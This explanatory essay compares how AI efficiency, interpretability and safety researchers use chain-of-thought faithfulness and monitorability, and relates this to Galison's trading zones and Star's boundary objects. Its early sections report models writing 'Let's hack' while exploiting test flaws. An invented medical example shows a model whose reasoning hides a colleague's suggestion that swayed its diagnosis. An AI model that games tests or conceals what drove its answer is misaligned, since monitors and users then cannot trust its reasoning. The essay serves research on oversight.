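# How separate research communities came to share a vocabulary for AI oversight

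## Three research communities and the reasoning text they all study

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the terms faithfulness and monitorability to describe the text that many AI models now write while working towards an answer. Faithfulness is, roughly, how accurately the text reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of the text can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating. Three groups use the terms: researchers who make models cheaper to run, those who explain how models work, and those who try to keep models safe. The groups started from different problems and still judge their results by different standards. Physicists, geneticists and cognitive scientists have come to share other terms in a similar way, and historians and sociologists of science have theories about how this happens.

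### Language models and their chains of thought

A language model is a program that has learned from examples to produce text. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, with a number (a weight) setting the strength of each connection. In training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on general-purpose AI, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. Because nobody writes a language model's instructions, its developers cannot simply look up how it reached a particular answer.

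Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens of English at about 75 words. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it, including the model's own output.

After this first training, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning. They reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer, so the reward can come from that check alone. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely in this way, to write at length before it answers or acts. The text it writes beforehand is called its chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace.

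The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a riddle to show how a reasoning model differs from a model without reasoning. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" at once and then fitted an explanation to each line. The reasoning model worked through the lines one by one, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on coffee.

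Generating reasoning text takes time and money. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. OpenAI bills these as output tokens, though customers see at most a summary. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model of 2026, at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a chain of thought of 900 tokens costs 4.5 cents, and a service that handles a million such questions a day would pay $45,000 a day for reasoning that its users never read. Researchers pay too, and *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) cites a bill of more than $2,700 for running one reasoning model through the standard tests.

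The same text is also evidence about the model because of how the network is built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves the model as working memory. On easier tasks the model could do without the text but tends to write its reasoning out anyway. The paper adds that where developers reward only the final answer, nothing directly pushes the model to make its reasoning look good, so the text may contain things that the answer would not. For example, models that exploited flaws in their tests have written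 "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

The text is still incomplete evidence, because a model can do some reasoning inside the network without writing it down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, measures how much. Redwood ran 14 models on 43 sets of tasks and blocked them from writing any reasoning before the answer. If a model can solve a task under those conditions, it could also solve that task in normal use without its reasoning appearing in the text.

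### Efficiency, interpretability and safety research

Efficiency researchers want the same accuracy from fewer tokens. They call the common fault overthinking, which *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines as spending tokens on thoughts that improve performance little or not at all. An early demonstration, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), shows one response with 13 solutions to the same problem. The models in that study also tended to write more solutions per problem on the easier problem sets.

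The usual remedy is efficiency training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers with less text. One method cuts off every response at a fixed length during training and rewards the model only if the correct answer appears before the cutoff. Researchers then report accuracy and length together, because either figure alone can mislead. *SeLaR* (2026) uses tokens per correct answer as its main measure. A model that spends 1,000 tokens on each problem and gets 80% right uses 1,250 tokens per correct answer. If training cuts the text to 700 tokens but accuracy drops to 50%, the figure rises to 1,400, so the model has become less efficient. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a good result, with responses 1.8 to 4.2 times shorter and essentially no loss of accuracy. None of these measures depends on whether the text is a true account of anything, so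 a model could write nonsense and still score well if the text was short and the answers were right.

Interpretability researchers care most about whether the account is true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of the branch that studies a network's internal mechanisms as understanding how the network makes decisions. It defines this understanding as the ability to use knowledge of those mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Researchers typically break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

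They also give a good reason to distrust explanations that merely sound right. A small network had learned modular addition, which works like a clock face, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers later found that it used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Most readers would have accepted a chain of thought that described carrying, even though it would have been false. Other interpretability researchers concentrate on why a model made one particular decision, and they treat a chain of thought as a candidate explanation that needs checking like any other.

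Safety researchers want to catch misbehaviour before it does harm. They typically use a monitor, which is a person or a second model that reads the first model's reasoning or actions and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene while an agent is running among its priorities for AI agents. A good monitor catches a high share of misbehaviour with a tolerable rate of false alarms, and what is tolerable depends on the setting. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again. A monitor can also work from a partial account of the model's reasoning,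 as long as the account includes the parts needed to spot misbehaviour.

Many people belong to more than one of these communities, which are defined here by a shared aim and customary kinds of evidence. Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, who both work on interpretability, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Yoshua Bengio signed the latter, sat on the steering committee in Singapore and was a senior adviser on *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues of what interpretability offers to safety. The communities' aims also overlap. Sharkey and colleagues list both monitoring for dangerous reasoning and cheaper, better use of models among the goals of interpretability.

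### One medical answer, three complaints

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 multiple-choice medical questions and added a sentence that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". The three communities read the same text very differently, as an invented case following this pattern shows.

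A doctor describes a patient to a reasoning model: a 45-year-old woman who is tired, has gained weight, feels cold, and has a slow pulse. The doctor offers five possible diagnoses and mentions that a colleague suspects depression. The model repeatedly picks depression. When the doctor leaves out the remark, the model correctly picks an underactive thyroid. When the remark is included, the model writes 900 tokens (about 675 words), going through the symptoms three times and explaining how each could fit depression, but it never mentions the colleague.

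An efficiency researcher sees a wrong diagnosis that took 900 tokens and asks whether 300 would have produced the same diagnosis. The second and third passes over the symptoms changed nothing, so the researcher counts them as overthinking, and would do so even if the diagnosis were right.

The interpretability researcher compares the text with what caused the answer. The runs without the remark show that the colleague's opinion influenced the answer, but the text attributes the answer only to the symptoms. The text is therefore unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible to a physician. The researcher might next look inside the network for where the remark takes effect.

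Safety researchers ask whether a monitor that has only the text could tell, before anyone wrote a prescription, that something other than the patient's condition had changed the diagnosis. A monitor could not tell this from these 675 words, so for safety researchers the defect is a missed warning.

If the model's 900 tokens included the sentence "The colleague suspects depression, so I will go with that," the monitor would have the information it needs. The efficiency researcher would be no happier. The interpretability researcher would have one true statement but would still need to check the other 880 or so tokens, which might well describe a weighing of symptoms that never took place.

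Then suppose efficiency training brings the text down to 300 tokens. If it removes only the repeated passes, nothing useful is lost. If it also removes the sentence about the colleague, the efficiency score improves just as much, but the monitor again can't detect the colleague's influence. Korbak and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, that a penalty on length might lead a model to skip important steps. Lewis-Lim and colleagues add that a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens to explain, while an admission that someone's suggestion swayed the answer may take a single sentence.

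Two of these researchers could read the original 900 tokens and both note that "the chain of thought is unfaithful", one meaning that the account is false and the other that a warning is missing. The changed version shows that these are separate faults, because it includes the warning but most of its account may still be false. This raises the questions of how groups with such different aims came to use the same words, and whether they share a concept when they do. A shared concept is already in doubt for at least one term in AI research. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that "alignment" covers several technical goals that can conflict, though it acknowledges that the claim still needs support from citation analyses, interviews or surveys.

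### What would show that the communities are converging

Joint authorship shows that people from different communities agreed on at least one text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* has about 40 authors from competing AI companies, a government institute, universities and independent groups. But it is a position paper, and people can sign the same recommendations while having different measurements in mind.

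Citations across communities are easy to count but hard to interpret. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found in *From Insights to Actions* that influential papers from outside interpretability often cited its findings without building on them. Shared tests are better evidence of a shared concept, because two groups that run the same procedure on the same model are measuring the same thing, whatever they call it. Shared reporting develops last, when companies publish results under a common heading, though the tests under that heading may differ. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report monitorability this way in their system cards, the reports that AI companies publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

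The most direct evidence would be a bibliometric study of co-authorship and citation across all three communities, but none appears to exist. The nearest is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which covers the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed on one side. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides. Most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, since the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

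Roytburg and Miller treat interpretability as part of safety, so their map cannot show a border between the two fields. They also leave out preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and so miss the newest work. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used different categories to classify 69,290 papers. They put work on interpreting highly capable systems under safety, and work on explaining narrower or already deployed models in a separate class. They call their definitions the main design decision of the study, and anyone who counted papers across efficiency, interpretability and safety would also have to choose definitions.

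One older study does bear on two of the three communities. Mosbach and colleagues built a network of 185,384 papers from those of two leading conferences on language processing, the works they cite and the works that cite them. Most citations of interpretability work came from outside the subfield, and papers on efficient methods cited it relatively often. The conference papers date from 2018 to 2023, so the two groups were reading each other's work before reasoning models gave them this kind of chain of thought to argue about. A newer project, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), includes interpretability among its four areas, but it has reported only a pilot, and it examines research standards rather than links between groups.

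Convergence therefore has to be inferred from individual papers, tests and company reports. One such paper is the study behind the medical example, in which researchers at the University of Sheffield and the drug company AstraZeneca took three training methods from efficiency research and scored the same models for both faithfulness and monitorability.

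## Trading zones: how physicists with different languages worked together

Physicists from separate research communities worked together long before AI researchers did. In the twentieth century, theorists, experimenters and instrument makers read different journals, went to different conferences and disagreed about what counts as proof, yet they built radar sets and particle detectors together. In *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, the historian of science Peter Galison explains how they managed it. He was answering a philosophical argument that implied such cooperation should be nearly impossible.

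### The problem of incommensurability

In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, a group of philosophers, held that science rests on plain reports of observation. Theories could change, but scientists could always compare them against the same reports. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend later argued instead that every report already depends on some theory, so a change of theory also changes what the observations mean. Kuhn concluded that the old and new theories are incommensurable, meaning that no neutral language can express both without loss.

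Their standard example is mass. In Newton's physics, an object's mass stays the same at any speed. In Einstein's theory, as physicists described it at the time, mass grows with speed, so an electron at 90% of the speed of light resists a sideways push about 2.3 times as strongly as one at rest. Kuhn held that physicists could measure the two masses in the same way only at low speeds, and that even then the two were different concepts. Feyerabend went further and claimed that what looks like one experiment on mass is really several, one for each theory.

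In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) recalls that his own research at first made the problem worse. Kuhn had identified scientific communities by their shared beliefs about what exists, how to investigate it and which laws it obeys. By those criteria, theorists and experimenters were separate communities even when they worked on the same particles in the same year. Galison had wanted a picture of physics like a layered stone wall, but ended up with "fragile, delaminating plywood", with gaps both between physicists before and after each new theory and between specialties at any given time.

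### Staggered breaks and local agreement

Galison begins by treating theory, experiment and instrument making as subcultures of physics, each with its own methods and standards, and none as the foundation for the others.

Galison then points out that these subcultures rarely change at the same time. When quantum mechanics overturned theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra, specific heats and the radiation from hot bodies much as before. They had good reason, since anyone testing a radically new theory will prefer an established instrument to an unproven one. He compares this to bricklaying, where a mason staggers the joints so that a gap in one row sits against a solid brick in the next.

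Staggering can't be the whole explanation, because if experimenters and theorists mean different things by "mass", continuity among the experimenters doesn't help the theorists. Galison adds that two groups can cooperate if they agree on how to exchange something, even if they disagree about what it is. He takes this idea from anthropology. In one Colombian valley, landowners regarded money as a neutral thing that could grow into capital. Some peasants believed that a peso note hidden in a godparent's hand during a baptism received the blessing in place of the child, and would later return to its owner, bringing other notes with it. A peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop, because both sides agreed on the price. Galison calls a setting for such local coordination a trading zone.

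The history of mass itself gave him a test. In the early 1900s four theorists had incompatible accounts of the electron:

- Max Abraham thought it was a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field.
- Hendrik Lorentz agreed about the field, but thought that the electron flattened as it moved.
- Henri Poincaré added a further force to stop Lorentz's electron from blowing apart.
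- Albert Einstein set aside what the electron was made of and started from how people measure space and time with rulers and clocks.

Two experimenters, Kaufmann and Bucherer, bent the paths of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields and worked out the electrons' mass from the bending. On Kuhn's account, no common measurement should exist at such high speeds, but all four theorists treated the results as relevant to their theories. Lorentz thought that Kaufmann's data had refuted his theory and wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin". Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment well, but he calculated predictions for it and designed his own version.

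This is strong evidence against Feyerabend's claim that there was no single experiment to discuss. Much of Kuhn's point still holds, because the four still meant different things by mass outside the laboratory, as Galison accepts. The case is also a fairly easy test of the idea, because all four men had learned the same electromagnetic theory. Groups that share less training are a harder test.

### The MIT Radiation Laboratory

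Physicists and radio engineers had much less in common when they came together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in late 1940. Their task at the Radiation Laboratory was to build radar around a British device that generated microwaves. The first staff worked in a single room, grouped by which part of the radar set they were building rather than by profession. An engineer who had recorded sound for the film company Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer shared a corner with a physicist from Yale. One experimenter argued for mixed groups because seminars left out too much detail and nobody read the written reports. By the end of the war the laboratory employed 3,900 people.

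Neither engineers nor physicists could solve the central problem alone. Engineers had simple rules for calculating what a circuit would do, but the rules worked only when the waves were much longer than the components. Microwaves are about as long as the components, so ordinary wires and resistors radiate the energy away. Engineers had to send the waves through hollow metal pipes instead. Physicists could describe the waves in a pipe with Maxwell's equations, which give the electric and magnetic fields at every point, but solving those equations for each bend and junction was too slow to be practical.

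The theorist Julian Schwinger and his group borrowed a method from engineers, the equivalent circuit. An engineer who needs to include a loudspeaker in a calculation can ignore its magnets and moving parts and replace it on paper with a few electrical components that give the same output for the same input. Schwinger's group did the same for microwave pipes. They worked out the fields around a junction once, kept only the effects that someone could measure at a distance from it, and represented those effects as hypothetical electrical components. Engineers could then combine junctions using ordinary circuit algebra, without using Maxwell's equations.

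In *What can particle physicists count on?*, Galison (1999) describes the result as a new working language in which the physicists supplied the vocabulary and the engineers the grammar, meaning the rules for combining terms. He was more careful in 2010, writing that he suspected the language was divided this way and that the pattern might not be universal. He had taken the idea from linguists who argue that when two peoples of unequal power develop a contact language, the weaker side often provides the grammar and the stronger side the words. Theoretical physicists did have far more prestige than radio engineers, so the case roughly fits, but equivalent circuits also brought in engineering words such as "voltage", which then needed new meanings at microwave frequencies.

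The trade also changed the physicists. After the war Schwinger worked on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact, where nobody could calculate what happens at arbitrarily high energies. He absorbed the details that no experiment could reach into a few adjustable quantities, as he had done with the inside of a junction. This became his approach to renormalization, the procedure that lets the theory give finite predictions. Schwinger credited the radar work, as did Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who had worked on radar in Japan and independently reformulated the same theory. Having both accounts makes the link harder to dismiss as one man's recollection.

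By the end of the war the mixture was called microwave physics, and the laboratory's seminars on circuits and testing grew into university courses.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Everyone at the Radiation Laboratory at least agreed that they were building radar, while physicists who used Monte Carlo simulation did not even agree on what kind of activity simulation was.

A Monte Carlo simulation uses random numbers to imitate a process that involves chance. To estimate what share of neutrons will get through a shield, for example, a computer follows one imaginary neutron at a time and draws a random number at each step to decide whether it bounces, is absorbed or carries on. If 1,200 out of 10,000 neutrons get through, the estimate is 12%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A second run with new random numbers might give 1,170. Nuclear weapons designers used these simulations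 to calculate how neutrons spread, and particle physicists later used them to predict how their detectors would respond.

Galison (1999) recounts in *Author's Response* that physicists argued fiercely about whether Monte Carlo simulation was theory or experiment. Some counted it as experiment because no two runs gave the same result. Others thought it represented nature better than equations could, because nature at that scale is also random. Both groups could run the same program and use the same result of 12%.

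Their disagreement still caused problems, mostly for the people who specialised in the technique. Neither theorists nor experimenters fully accepted these specialists, though a student could earn a doctorate in physics by simulating part of a detector that might never exist. David Gooding, a historian and philosopher of science who reviewed Galison's book, doubted that simulation was so new, because scientists had used thought experiments since the seventeenth century. Galison accepted the precedent but replied that physicists at the time had experienced simulation as a break with the past, and that simulation, unlike thought experiments, had produced a new class of physicist.

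### From jargon to pidgin to creole

Galison sorts the languages of trading zones by how much people can do with them. A jargon, at the lower end, is a handful of terms that two groups share. His smallest example is a single number. Around 1990, mathematicians were counting the curves of a given type that fit on a certain geometric surface. They had found 2,875 of the first type and 609,250 of the second. For the third type, two Norwegian mathematicians used a computer and got 2,682,549,425. Physicists working on string theory got 317,206,375 by a method that the mathematicians could not follow. The Norwegians then found a mistake in their program, and the corrected figure matched the physicists'. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

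A pidgin is a simplified language that people build from two or more others to deal with outsiders, and it is nobody's mother tongue. The Motu people of Papua New Guinea used a reduced form of their language for trade, and the colonial police later adopted and expanded it. Galison finds a counterpart in a textbook on quantum field theory that James Bjorken and Sidney Drell published in two volumes in the 1960s. The first volume, for experimenters, gives rules for drawing diagrams, turning each part into a mathematical expression, and calculating the result. The second, for theorists, gives the proofs. The central symbol, the Greek letter psi, describes a single particle in the first volume, but in the second it stands for something that creates and destroys particles at every point in space. Readers of either volume can still agree on how a photon should recoil from an electron.

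When a pidgin grows rich enough for children to learn it as their first language, linguists call it a creole. Galison compares a creole to a scientific field in which students can train from the start, such as biochemistry. Many contact languages never get that far. Some of the Korean-English pidgins of the early 1950s vanished when the Korean War ended. Nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to establish "neutronics" as a field after 1945, but it more or less disappeared.

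Galison denies that "language" is only a metaphor here. Algebra, programming languages and circuit diagrams also have symbols and rules for combining them, and he sees no principled reason not to call them languages. The case that best fits his argument comes from genomics. In an abstract among Cardiff University's *Publications*, Jeff Shrager describes BioBike, an online computing platform whose vocabulary biologists and programmers extended together. They used the same terms to write programs and to talk to each other, so their pidgin was literally a language.

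But calling these systems languages doesn't show that they develop as pidgins do. The evidence for simplification is good, because Bjorken and Drell removed proofs and exceptions much as people drop subordinate clauses when talking to a foreigner, though some calculations in their first volume are longer than the proofs in the second. Galison supports his claim about who supplies the grammar with one case and a suspicion. The parallel with creoles is weaker still, since nobody learns biochemistry as a first language, and the physicists and engineers at MIT could always fall back on English. Linguists themselves dispute the categories. In *Subaltern Currents and Transgressive Waves*, Faraclas and Rodríguez Iglesias question "pidgin", "creole" and even "language". If they are right, Galison's stages lose some support, though his historical cases don't depend on them. The comparison is most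 useful as a source of questions, such as what each side leaves out when it addresses the other, and Galison first offered it largely for that purpose.

### Four kinds of trading zone

Groups can also cooperate without building a new language. Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) make this their main objection to Galison in *Trading zones revisited*. They think his account works for biochemistry and similar cases but covers only one of several possibilities. Their classification, first published in 2007, sorts collaborations by how far the groups end up merging and how much coercion it took to make them cooperate.

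| | The groups merge | The groups stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Biochemistry, which took what it needed from the languages of chemistry and biology | Gravitational-wave physicists and astronomers planning joint observations |
| **Coerced** | A company buys a rival and imposes its own tools and terms until the two teams work alike (an invented example) | Galley slaves, who need not even know that they are moving a ship |

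Collins and colleagues call a voluntary trading zone whose groups stay separate "fractionated", because each group shares only a fraction of its way of working. The groups may share a boundary object, which each uses in its own way, or a language. Someone who masters the language of a specialty without practising the specialty has what Collins and colleagues call interactional expertise. They distinguish this from contributory expertise, which a review in American Scientist (2008) describes as enough skill and tacit knowledge to take part fully, for instance by performing experiments.

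Collins says he acquired interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics without doing the mathematics. In the proposed test, which resembles Alan Turing's test for machines, an outsider tries to pass for a physicist in conversation, without anyone having to calculate or handle equipment. In an example from industry, three interpreters supported the transfer of technology from a Japanese steel company to a Brazilian one for more than 30 years, and had to become fluent in steelmaking as well as in Japanese and Portuguese. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins stretches the concept until activists, journalists and some science administrators all count as equals in knowledge, which makes it less useful.

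In 2017 Collins and colleagues added four arrangements to the original scheme, two of them voluntary. In one, a group sends some of its members to live among another group and report how it thinks, as gravitational-wave physicists did with astronomers. In December 2016 one physicist emailed colleagues that the astronomers would rather receive more alerts about possible signals than fewer. In the other, a group recruits people who trained in the other field.

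The other two arrangements resemble that of the galley slaves, except that the workers are paid. In the first, a contractor works to a customer's specification. Someone can install an earthquake sensor this way without knowing that it will help physicists discard false signals. This works only if the customer can specify everything in advance. Collins and Evans's research group hired a software firm to build a program for its experiments, but the firm charged extra for every change that came with a better understanding of the task. The group ended up employing a programmer as part of the team. In the second arrangement, the multidisciplinary project, many specialists deliver their own pieces without trying to understand each other's. Collins and colleagues expect most such projects to fail unless a manager can talk to every specialist in the specialist's own terms.

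Galison can reasonably reject the charge that he described only mergers. The theorists, experimenters and engineers he studied kept their separate identities, and he says repeatedly that trade does not require them to give these up. He also treats the alternative concepts, boundary objects and interactional expertise, as extreme cases of his own theory. He likens a boundary object to a word from a trading language without the grammar, and he describes interactional expertise as fluency in the simplified talk that specialists use with outsiders and over lunch.

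The second of these is less convincing, because the physicist who wrote the email had to predict how astronomers would react to a proposal. That seems to require knowing how astronomers talk among themselves, since a simplified version of their language for outsiders might well leave out the preferences that would shape their reaction. Collins and colleagues are therefore right that learning another group's language differs from inventing a joint one. They are less fair in treating biochemistry as Galison's model case, because most of his evidence concerns groups that never merged.

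### When a trading zone forms

Other scholars have applied the idea beyond physics, among them the philosopher Paul Thagard, who used it for cognitive science. Galison limits it to groups that differ in a stable way, so that methods, values and standards of proof tend to go together. The idea cannot describe trade between theorists and experimenters in Galileo's time, because that division did not exist then. Nor does the division fit the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin, who was both.

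The groups also need a reason to work together. At MIT the reason was the war, while the mathematicians and string theorists could each help the other with their goals. The groups need not be equals, as the engineers' influence on Schwinger shows. But if one side is so dominant that it accepts nothing from the other, it imposes its ways instead of trading.

They must also agree on how to exchange things and how to tell when an exchange has succeeded, though this agreement can be minimal. In *Trading Zones Between Thick and Thin*, Zeitlyn (2026) discusses silent trade, in which the two parties never meet. One leaves goods in a neutral place, the other sets goods beside them, and they adjust the piles until both are satisfied and each takes the other's. Zeitlyn concedes that even these parties must share some idea of what an exchange is.

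Regular access to each other's work helps. *Life in the Trading Zone*, a study of an interactive marketing organisation, found that people from different communities coordinated by making their work visible and legible to one another. They don't need to share a building to do this, since the electron theorists and experimenters traded by post. Galison speculates that a contact language may be more likely to last when three or more groups are involved, because no single group can then easily absorb it.

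Even where these conditions hold, cooperation can fail. Disputes over water in the Florida Everglades brought together regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests, and some of their early meetings broke down. They eventually negotiated over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water, without giving up their conflicting values. Galison, who cites the case, says nobody yet understands systematically why this approach works in some disputes and not in others.

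## Boundary objects: cooperation without an agreed definition

The groups in Galison's trading zones usually develop at least a few common terms. Some groups cooperate with even less in common, by using the same thing, called a boundary object, for different purposes. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of a Californian natural history museum between 1907 and 1939.

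### The Museum of Vertebrate Zoology

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She was an amateur naturalist who wanted a record of California's disappearing wildlife. She paid for the building, the salaries and the expeditions, approved spending in minute detail, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. The museum was for research from the start, and a notice on its front door read "NO PUBLIC EXHIBITS".

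Her first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to extend Darwin's theory. Darwin had said little about which forces in the environment drive natural selection, and Grinnell hoped to explain selection by how environments change. He needed to know which animals lived where, at what season and in what conditions, over decades, which was more than one person could record.

The people who helped him had their own reasons. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and wanted scientific backing for their conservation work. Trappers mostly wanted money. Alexander complained that they "can't see anything in a skin except its commercial value" and that they broke the skulls by killing animals with a blow to the head. University administrators valued the museum for the money and prestige it brought. When the university's president wrote to Alexander about her work in terms of its cost, Grinnell consoled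 her by saying that such men didn't know any better.

### Standardized methods

Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to two things, standardized methods and boundary objects.

Grinnell told collectors to number everything from an expedition in a single series, whether it was a skin, a nest or an egg, and to record where they had caught each animal, including the county and the altitude. One zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat". Collectors also had to write full, carefully punctuated notes, even when the details seemed pointless, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need.

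Grinnell could use dead animals as evidence about environments because they came with labels and notes. He and his colleagues listed the species that collectors had found at each place and used the lists to map where each species lived. They then mapped environmental conditions such as temperature and rainfall, laid one set of maps over the other, and looked for the closest match. If a mouse lived in both warm and cold places but never where rainfall dropped below a certain level, rainfall would explain the limits of its range better than temperature.

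Collectors did not have to understand this reasoning, or even believe in evolution, because the instructions covered only how to do the work. But Grinnell could not ask for too much, because his collectors had to follow the rules while camping in the wilderness, catching small animals and bribing farmers to keep specimens intact.

### The definition and the four types

Star and Griesemer define a boundary object as something "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Its structure is loose when several groups use it together and becomes much tighter when one group uses it for its own work. It can be a physical thing or an abstract one. They found four types at the museum:

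- A repository is an indexed collection from which people can take what they need without having to discuss their purposes. The museum's store of specimens was one.
- An ideal type is a description that leaves out local detail and so fits no single case exactly. The concept of a species was one, because it described no particular specimen but both amateurs and professionals could use it.
- Coincident boundaries are a common outline that each group fills in differently. Collectors and biologists both used maps of California, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones.
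- Standardized forms capture the same information in the same way wherever people fill them in. Collectors completed one whenever they obtained an animal.

The last type overlaps with standardized methods, so the paper's two explanations are not fully separate.

The evidence is also limited. Star and Griesemer call their discussion suggestive rather than conclusive, and they admit to a "managerial bias" because the university archive kept the administrators' records in one place, while the amateurs' were scattered. They studied only one museum, and it succeeded. A museum that failed might also have had specimens, maps and forms, so the case shows how these objects can support cooperation but not how much they contributed to it.

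### Star's clarification in 2010

The concept spread to fields from medicine to organisation theory, and many scholars began to apply the term to anything that people interpreted differently. Star tried to correct this in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object", 2010), an essay she wrote for a French journal. A German translation appears in *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (Star, 2017), a posthumous collection of her work.

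She explained that she had been arguing against the assumption, common in the 1980s, that people must agree before they can cooperate. In her fieldwork among scientists, agreement was rare and fragile, but they still cooperated without much trouble.

Different interpretations are therefore only one part of the concept. A boundary object must also meet a need for information or coordination that arises from the groups' work together. The groups must also move back and forth between a loose version they share and precise versions that each makes for its own use. Star thought that scholars had often ignored this movement or confused it with flexible interpretation.

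Star's earlier research includes an example of the movement. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist David Ferrier applied electric current to monkeys' brains to find out which area controlled which function. He also wanted to publish on the human brain but had no human subjects, so he copied the areas he had mapped in monkeys onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to explaining the traffic in Cleveland with a plan of the Paris metro. Ferrier's paper was still a great success, and doctors and laboratory researchers could use the map to talk to each other and exchange data. When either group needed an accurate map, for surgery or for studying injuries, they adapted his drawing.

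The map helped people coordinate even though no human evidence supported it, so a shared object's usefulness does not show that it is accurate. Star does not make much of this warning.

Star and Griesemer said that their four types were not a complete list, and Star repeated this in 2010. Erhard Schüttpelz argues instead, in a commentary in the German collection, that the four types form a complete system. The dispute matters little for deciding whether a particular thing is a boundary object, since Star's conditions are the same for every type.

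### What happens when someone standardizes the movement

Star argues that, over time, people often try to control the movement between loose and precise versions. In a passage that Samuel Moore quotes, she writes that administrators or regulators especially try "to standardize and make equivalent" the two. Her example is digital mapping. Different professions could adapt older maps to their own purposes, but a mapping database gives everything coordinates and fixed categories, which removes much of the difference between the common version and the local ones.

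Standards can be very useful, and Star cites the effort to standardize climate data as one that helps humanity. But she argues that every standardized system creates residual categories, such as "none of the above", for whatever does not fit. Star (2010) notes in *Residual Categories* that most surveys have at least one.

Star had come across such leftovers in her own research. Doctors in nineteenth-century England asked the families of people with epilepsy to record seizures on printed forms, with checklists for symptoms and times. The families added notes in the margins about what they thought mattered, such as the patient eating too much hot soup or being out in the night air. The doctors filed the forms and ignored the notes. In Grinnell's archive, Star opened a box of papers and found a dried-out bluebird with a letter from a man who had picked it up in his front garden and wanted to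 know what it was. The bird was useless to the museum's research because it had no proper label or record of its habitat, but someone had kept it among the receipts.

The people whom a standard leaves out may start to work together and create new boundary objects, which administrators may later standardize. Star offers this cycle as a rough sketch and says that studying it would take new methods and historical research, because it can last for decades. The cycle is therefore a hypothesis, but it is easier to check what a standard leaves out than what happens afterward. If a regulator adopted a single test of faithfulness for AI models, for example, researchers could immediately look for kinds of unfaithful reasoning that the test did not cover.

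### Whether a word can be a boundary object

Star's audiences often asked whether a single word could be a boundary object. She said it could in some circumstances. When archaeologists and classical scholars worked together on the Rosetta Stone, a few of its words, or even one, could have been a boundary object between them because of how their work was connected. But listeners can interpret any word in different ways, and she thought the philosophy of language dealt better with this ordinary ambiguity. In an email discussion years earlier, *some thoughts on boundary objects* (Star, 1997), she had also ruled out a sentence that someone says only once. She wrote that the concept worked best for reasonably long-lasting arrangements between communities.

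The Rosetta Stone is an unusual case because the scholars were studying the words themselves. A technical term such as "faithfulness" is more like "species" at the museum. Collectors and biologists used that word together with specimens, labels and lists, so two people with different ideas of what a species is could still put the same bird in the same drawer.

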